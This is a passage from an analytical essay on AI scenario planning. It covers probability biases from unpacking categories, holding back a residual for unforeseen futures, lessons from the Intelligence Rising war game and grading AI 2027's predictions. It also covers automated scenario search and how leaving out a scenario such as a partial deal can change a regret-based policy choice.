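Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) found it again among hospitality managers. Hirt and Castellan (1988) objected in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* that some of the shift may be reasonable. If the ignition branch is missing, a person may file an ignition fault under a remaining branch that seems close enough. A reader of AI scenarios could likewise file a war over Taiwan under "race". A team that wants to know what its readers have overlooked must therefore first define each scenario's boundaries.

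Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

People usually judge an outcome more probable when its parts are listed, because a vague description brings less to mind. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave it a probability of 58 percent. Others gave heart disease 22 percent, cancer 18 percent and other natural causes 33 percent, for a total of 73 percent.

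The same thing can happen to a set of scenarios. Suppose three named scenarios have support of 5, 3 and 2, and "something else" has support of 2. The probability of "something else" is then about 17 percent (2/12). If somebody replaces it with four specific futures that have support of 1.5 each, those four together get 37.5 percent (6/16), although nothing in the world has changed.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found this effect among doctors who read about a woman with abdominal pain. Those who saw two possible diagnoses gave "none of the above" a 50 percent chance. Others saw the same list with three more diagnoses, and gave a total of 69 percent to the three additions and "none of the above".

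Unpacking a category into examples doesn't always raise its estimated probability. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that unusual examples could lower it. If a team illustrates "something else" only with an AI that keeps people in a zoo, readers may give that category less weight than if the team had offered no example.

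In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock tested how scenario exercises affect experts' forecasts. The experts worked through possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for Japan. Thinking about many futures in detail made each seem more likely, so the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 percent. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea. The exercises tended to make forecasts worse because they led experts to assign higher probabilities to large changes that did not happen.

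One of those changes, Quebec's secession, came close to happening in 1995, when voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. An expert who gave it a substantial chance was not being foolish. It is also unclear whether the bias towards change carries over to AI. The alternative to a dramatic story in Tetlock's cases was that things stayed much as they were, whereas rapid progress is already the default in AI and a plateau would be a surprise.

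Training seems to reduce such mistakes. In a forecasting tournament for American intelligence agencies, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues taught some volunteers to use scenarios while making sure that their probabilities did not add up to more than 100 percent, and taught others the basics of probability. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) reports that both lessons improved accuracy, and that the one on probability helped more. A team that writes AI scenarios can apply the simplest part of this training by adding up its probabilities.

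### Holding back a residual

The *residual* is the probability that a team reserves for outcomes its named scenarios don't cover. If a team gives three scenarios 50, 30 and 20 percent, the residual is zero. To reserve 30 percent, the team would multiply each figure by 0.7.

| | No residual | 30% held back |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 50% | 35% |
| Second scenario | 30% | 21% |
| Third scenario | 20% | 14% |
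| Anything else | 0% | 30% |

The first scenario is still 2.5 times as likely as the third. Keeping that ratio is sensible if the team has no idea what it has missed. If it suspects that it had been counting most of the missing futures under the second scenario, it should take more of the 30 percent from that scenario. If it later writes a fourth scenario and gives it 10 percent, that should normally come out of the residual, leaving 20 percent.

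*AI 2040* has a category called "Other", which according to Hamamoto includes Plan S, the indefinite halt. Larsen's probability for this category can be at most 21 percent, because Larsen gives Plan D 50 percent and the lowest figures that any author gave the other four plans in the table add up to 29. That 21 percent has to cover both a halt and everything else in the category, including the deals that did not fit in the flowchart.

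Choosing the size of a residual is mostly guesswork, but a team can make the guess less arbitrary by first naming a few futures it left out and estimating the probability of each. It could give 8 percent to a partial treaty that lasts, 6 percent to a government takeover for domestic reasons and 4 percent to two governments that each slow AI down because they fear their own citizens. Those add up to 18 percent without counting futures nobody has thought of, so a residual of 5 percent would be far too small. Listing futures separately tends to inflate such estimates, so the team should also show a short list to one group and a longer list to another. If the two groups' estimates imply very different residuals, a figure between them is safer than either.

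Past failures would be a better guide to the chance that a scenario set misses what actually happens, but few AI scenario sets are old enough to check. If three of eight comparable sets had missed, a standard rule for small samples would add one to the failures and two to the total, giving an estimate of 4/10, or 40 percent. The share of combinations that a set leaves out can't replace this estimate, because combinations are not equally likely.

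A team can also choose the residual by comparing the penalties for setting it too high and too low. One common scoring rule gives forecasters a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability they gave to what happened, so the penalty rises steeply when something they thought nearly impossible occurs. Compared with a residual of 5 percent, a residual of 30 percent adds ln(0.95/0.70), or 0.31, to the penalty if a named scenario happens, and subtracts ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.79, if something else does. The larger residual is the better choice whenever the true chance of something else is above about 15 percent, which is not a high threshold for a subject as new as superintelligence.

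Planning for the residual is harder than choosing its size, because it has no story, actors or warning signs. Suppose a policy works in the first two scenarios in the table and fails in the third. Without a residual, the policy has an 80 percent chance of working. With one, the chance is between 56 percent, if the policy fails in every unnamed future, and 86 percent, if it works in all of them. The official can't narrow that range without saying something about those futures.

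The residual may also contain futures that call for opposite policies. One unnamed future might be a long plateau, in which an emergency programme wastes money, and another a sudden disaster, in which the same programme saves lives. The ability to change course helps in both, for example through contracts that a government can cancel, money it has not yet committed and staff who can move to a new problem. These measures cost money in every named scenario, and an official who asks for them will have no scenario to cite when justifying the expense to the finance ministry.

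## Testing a scenario set and using it for decisions

Officials can look for some of the futures that a set of scenarios has missed. People who act out a scenario may reach endings its writers never considered. Anyone can compare dated predictions with what happened, and a computer program can search for endings nobody has written down. These methods catch different mistakes, but a set can pass all three tests and still be incomplete.

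### Playing out the race

The writers of a scenario decide what every actor does, whereas in a game different people play the actors and can ruin one another's plans. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies.

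Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among the branches of a fixed tree of technologies. It can keep these choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the teams' moves at once, rolling dice where the outcome is uncertain. The technology at the top of the tree is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it usually has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

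The argument that ends in dominance, war or extinction is mostly about who reaches superintelligence first. In the game, several teams often built the most advanced AI in the same final turn. Each team rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. Suppose each system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, independently of the others. The chance of a good ending is then 70 percent with one developer, 49 percent (0.7²) with two and 34 percent (0.7³) with three, even if the developers never fight.

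The sessions also produced situations that written scenarios rarely develop:

- One bloc led in AI research while the other led in hacking, and the hackers stole the leader's work on the last turn, when nobody had time to adjust.
- A team gained a decisive advantage through cyber power before anyone had built the most advanced AI, although this was uncommon.
- An American company in partnership with its government kept the final say over releasing the AI, while the government protected it with military force.

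Only a few games included a deal to slow AI down or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity chose to cheat. Even when everybody complied, the teams typically still had to roll dice to determine whether the AI was safe. A scenario set should include the possibility that everyone obeys a treaty and the AI is still unsafe.

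Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that games often went better when players paused before reaching the most advanced AI. But no team that had such a system ready delayed its release over safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players already knew about AI risk and worried about it. This is some evidence against scenarios in which a leader stops at the last moment, such as the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, though players in a game face no real consequences for stopping or winning.

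How often something happened in the game is a poor guide to how likely it is in reality. Three people who helped design the game and ran the sessions wrote up their impressions, but they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also partly determined some results. An American government that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks, which helps explain why full nationalisation was rarer in America than in China. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be, which left little room for a plateau.

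The players were mostly from Europe and North America. Those who played China's leaders usually took safety at least as seriously as those who played America's, but that shows how Western players imagine the Chinese government. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one.

Players often objected when a single company became rich enough to take control of the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought this objection might be realistic, or might show that people struggle to imagine extreme outcomes, and pointed to the East India Company as a precedent for such a powerful company. A team that uses a game to test its scenarios should record both what players did and which outcomes they refused to believe.

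### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions to check its accuracy. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and expressed the result as the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 50 percent means progress was half as fast as predicted. They put the overall pace at about 65 percent in February 2026 and, with more data, raised it to about 75 percent in July. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

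The overall figure depends on how the AI Futures Project combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent in February, while treating every prediction separately, which the team thought was a worse method, gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The team reported that computing power was mostly on schedule but AI's contribution to research was behind, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. That contribution did grow during 2025, but from a lower starting point than the team had originally believed.

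Dividing the scenario's timings by the pace gives revised dates. In the scenario, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. A pace of 0.65 stretches that to 32 to 51 months, or about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029, and a pace of 0.75 gives August 2027 to December 2028. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* moved the slower range back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because its two authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly. METR has since found an acceleration at Anthropic, which points to earlier dates.

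Outside assessments are broadly similar. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from autumn 2025, found reality about one month behind the scenario's predictions for mid-2025, which it called the easiest to verify. Events that should have taken five months took six, or about 83 percent of the predicted pace. Forecasters at FutureSearch, who had studied the team's models before publication, expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, they thought many of its specific predictions were close to reality.

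Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, but it would have prepared an official in early 2025 better than most other forecasts.

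This is a good record, but it is almost entirely a record of capabilities, money and computing power. The race and slowdown endings share the same story until October 2027, so nothing that happens before then can favour one over the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence, makes this clear:

odds of race to slowdown afterwards = odds beforehand × P(record | race) / P(record | slowdown)

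Here P(record | race) is the chance of seeing this record if the world is heading for the race ending. Since the record is equally likely under both endings, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

The record does count against futures with much slower progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts with 40 percent on the race, 20 percent on the slowdown and 40 percent on a plateau, and that the record is twice as likely under either of the first two as under a plateau. The reader should then move to 50, 25 and 25 percent, which leaves the race twice as likely as the slowdown. An ending the team never wrote, such as a partial treaty signed in 2028, would gain by the same proportion if it assumed the same progress until then.

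A scenario's claims about politics may also fail while its claims about technology hold up. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of a race to superintelligence. It marks his claim that secret algorithms would give America a durable lead as wrong, because Chinese models are only about three to six months behind. His predictions of an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage are still pending. Who wins the race depends heavily on whether a lead lasts, so an official can learn more about the scenario's ending from this failure than from several correct predictions about coding.

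*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent project, puts predictions that nobody can test yet in a separate category. Officials could use the same category for the parts of a scenario about governments, to see whether its good score covers any of the decisions they will have to make.

### Searching for missing endings

Polyscene, the program with which Abdelwahed and colleagues found eight possible patterns of war among six countries, tests how much of the future a set covers. It treats scenario planning as a search for diversity, which means that it looks for as many different endings as it can reach instead of the most likely one. It works in four steps:

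1. An analyst describes every kind of event that can happen, including who can cause it, what must already be true and what it changes. The war model has 65 kinds, based on a standard list for classifying news.
2. The analyst chooses the uncertainties that separate one ending from another, what the organisation cares about and what each actor wants. In the war model, endings differ by which of the 15 pairs of countries are at war.
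3. A script sets the starting position from the news and other records, here as of 1 January 2021.
4. The program searches every sequence of events up to a maximum length, rejects those that break its rules and keeps one story for each different ending.

The rules express the usual standards for a good scenario in logical form. Actors must have a reason for what they do, events must connect, and the story can't contradict itself. The story must also include a change in something the organisation cares about and end differently from what the organisation expects.

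In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, the model allows 14 sequences of at most three events, including one in which nothing happens. The rules eliminate all but two. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally and the oil cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the economy grows.

In the six-country model, the search put five pairs of countries at war in at least one story, including the three that did fight. Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would include all three about 2 percent of the time. But random picking is too easy a comparison, because anyone who followed the news in 2021 would have put Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, near the top of the list. Abdelwahed and colleagues did not compare the program with a group of experts who had the same information.

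The number of endings also depends on how long the stories can be.

| Maximum number of events | Different endings found |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 |

Raising the maximum from five events to seven adds three endings, including one with Russia at war with Ukraine and Iran at war with the United States. Both wars were under way in June 2025. The five-event search had found each war separately but not both together, and governments may have to plan quite differently for two wars at once.

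The program can reach the right ending through the wrong events. In its story of the war in Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support against Russia before the invasion. In a second model, of the Panama Canal, the program correctly found that some cargo would take another route, but its story gave the cause as a blocked canal instead of a drought. The story also sent the ships around South America, when the shipping company Maersk had moved the cargo across Panama by rail, which the model didn't include. The program keeps only one story per ending, so an official would never see the others, even if one of them were more realistic.

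The program also deliberately leaves out the expected future. Its set of war scenarios has no ending in which all six countries stay at peace, because peace was expected at the start. Most of the pairs of countries did stay at peace. An AI team that used the same rule might get a useful plateau scenario if it expected superintelligence, but it would leave that scenario out if it expected a plateau.

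Nobody appears to have used Polyscene on AI governance yet. Abdelwahed and colleagues found the work much easier when an established list of events already existed. An AI team would probably have to write much of its own list, which would need to include partial deals, court cases, leaks and elections.

### When to reconsider a plan

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in 2026, recommend that officials use AI forecasts to structure scenarios instead of building a plan around one date, much as military staff prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

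They also want conditional forecasts. A 20 percent chance of some event is of little use to a minister if nobody knows whether a new policy would raise or lower it. A more useful forecast would give the chance of an arms race with and without tighter export controls.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance which developments should make them reconsider. Their examples include AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, governments would need to revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which advanced AI takes a long time to arrive.

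They warn against making the response automatic, since AI has already passed many milestones without much change in policy and people often disagree about what a milestone means. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, said that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Whether that means AI has automated half of the research depends on how much of research is writing code. A government that had promised to act at 50 percent would have to settle that question first, but if it had promised only to hold a review, it could start right away.

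How long a government can wait before acting depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in pre-release tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Governments can wait to help workers until jobs and wages visibly change, but they have to pass the laws and build the retraining programmes beforehand. Expert staff, better tests of AI systems and channels for talking to other governments are useful on any timetable.

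This is sensible advice for a slow or moderately fast future. It is less useful if AI research accelerates within months, because officials may see the sign too late to respond. According to the report itself, much of what it recommends would not be ready on the shortest timetables, so governments should start now with whatever they can do quickly. Scenario writers can help by stating how much time each warning sign leaves before the decision it should inform. If a government needs a year to negotiate a treaty, a sign that appears two months before the treaty would become useless comes too late.

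### How a missing scenario changes a choice

Leaving out one scenario can change a decision. Suppose a government can spend its whole budget either on negotiating a comprehensive treaty or on resilience, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. It considers only two scenarios, one in which a full treaty is feasible and one in which the great powers race.

The government doesn't trust anyone's probabilities, so it uses a rule that doesn't use them. For each policy in each scenario, it works out the *regret*, which is how much worse the policy does than the best available policy in that scenario. It then chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

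| Policy | Full treaty feasible | Race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty only | 10 (regret 0) | 1 (regret 3) | 3 |
| Resilience | 5 (regret 5) | 4 (regret 0) | 5 |

The government chooses the treaty policy, because 3 is less than 5. Suppose somebody then adds a scenario with a partial deal, in which the powers limit a few dangerous uses of AI but never agree on more. The treaty policy scores 2 there, because the government spent everything on a full agreement that the powers never reached. Resilience scores 8, because the deal prevents the worst attacks and the defences handle most of the rest.

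| Policy | Full treaty feasible | Partial deal | Race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty only | 10 (regret 0) | 2 (regret 6) | 1 (regret 3) | 6 |
| Resilience | 5 (regret 5) | 8 (regret 0) | 4 (regret 0) | 5 |

The best choice is now resilience. Neither policy's score in the original scenarios has changed.

If the treaty policy instead scored 4 under a partial deal, perhaps because the negotiators could use their work to improve the deal, its regret there would be 4 and the government would still choose it. The choice changes only if resilience scores more than 5 points higher than the treaty policy in the new scenario. A team that is short of time should therefore look first for missing futures in which its preferred policy does much worse than an alternative.

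However, the rule gives an unlikely scenario as much influence as a likely one. With only the first two scenarios, the treaty policy has the higher average score if a full treaty has more than a 37.5 percent chance of being feasible. That threshold is far above the 3 to 15 percent chance that *AI 2040* gives its own plan. An official who accepted similar odds would choose resilience without hearing about the partial deal.

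A missing policy can matter as much as a missing scenario. Suppose the government again has only the first two scenarios but also considers a policy of preparing to win the race, which scores 0 if a full treaty is feasible and 8 in a race. The best score in a race rises from 4 to 8, so the treaty policy's largest regret rises from 3 to 7. The largest regret is still 5 for resilience and is 10 for the new policy. The government therefore switches from the treaty policy to resilience, even though the policy it added ranks last by this rule. Officials who use a regret table should try adding and removing policies as well as scenarios.

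### Whether the stories change the race

Scenarios can also influence the decisions they describe. Richard Ngo argued, for example, that a cautious group's fast timetable makes slower ones look less achievable. O'Sullivan goes further in the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that the prophecy of superintelligence is self-fulfilling. Investors fund companies because they think superintelligence is close, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their own companies. Talk of a race with China then makes restraint look unpatriotic.

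Each of these steps is plausible, but O'Sullivan doesn't measure any of them. Investors may also have been responding to products that people pay for. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to show that money or policy moved after a story spread, and moved more than the technology alone could explain.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined three texts in more detail: MIRI's argument that superintelligence would probably wipe out humanity, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, and a text from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on the harm AI does now, especially to marginalised people. In all three, the future is more or less settled unless people adopt the author's remedy.

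Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar thinking in government policy. A 2023 US executive order, for example, used the amount of computing power in a training run as a sign of danger, which they think assumes too simple a link between computing power and risk. But they admit they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing them. Their evidence is three texts and a resemblance to some laws, which isn't enough to show that the stories caused the laws.

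Better evidence that a forecast can help fulfil itself comes from the computer chip industry. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly. Sarma and colleagues describe how the industry turned this observation into a shared plan, and quote Moore's later remark that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind. AI companies could treat a forecast of superintelligence the same way. But chipmakers controlled most of what they needed to fulfil the prediction, whereas no single group controls whether two governments sign a treaty or go to war.

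Vice President Vance's interest in *AI 2027* is weaker evidence of influence. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, Vance appeared to refer to the scenario in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China. This shows that the scenario had an audience, but not that it changed anything. His Paris speech about AI opportunity came two months before *AI 2027*, so the scenario couldn't have influenced it, though older stories about superintelligence could have.

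There is also weak evidence that taking part in a scenario changes people's minds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had the impression that the game made players more willing to believe in very rapid change. The facilitators themselves became more worried about a war over AI, and more willing to accept China winning the race if Western countries kept their independence. But ChatGPT appeared during the same years, so the game may not have been the main cause.

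Scenario writers can fairly answer critics that warnings are supposed to change what happens. *AI 2027* was written to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards a good future. If its race ending frightened governments into a treaty, the scenario would have been very successful as a warning even though its forecast was wrong. Anyone who later scored the scenario would have to allow for that.

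This answer justifies publishing a warning, but it doesn't show how readers will respond. A reader who takes the extinction ending seriously may want to slow down, while another who mainly remembers that China is two months behind may want to go faster. The risk of encouraging a race is greater when the scenario set includes few alternatives to racing, because an official who can't see a workable agreement has less reason to look for one.

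A team could test this before publishing by showing one group of officials two scenarios, a race and a full treaty, and showing a second group the same two plus a partial deal. It could then ask both groups which policies they would support. If the second group were much more willing to open limited talks with Beijing, the team would know that leaving out the partial deal could make such a deal less likely.
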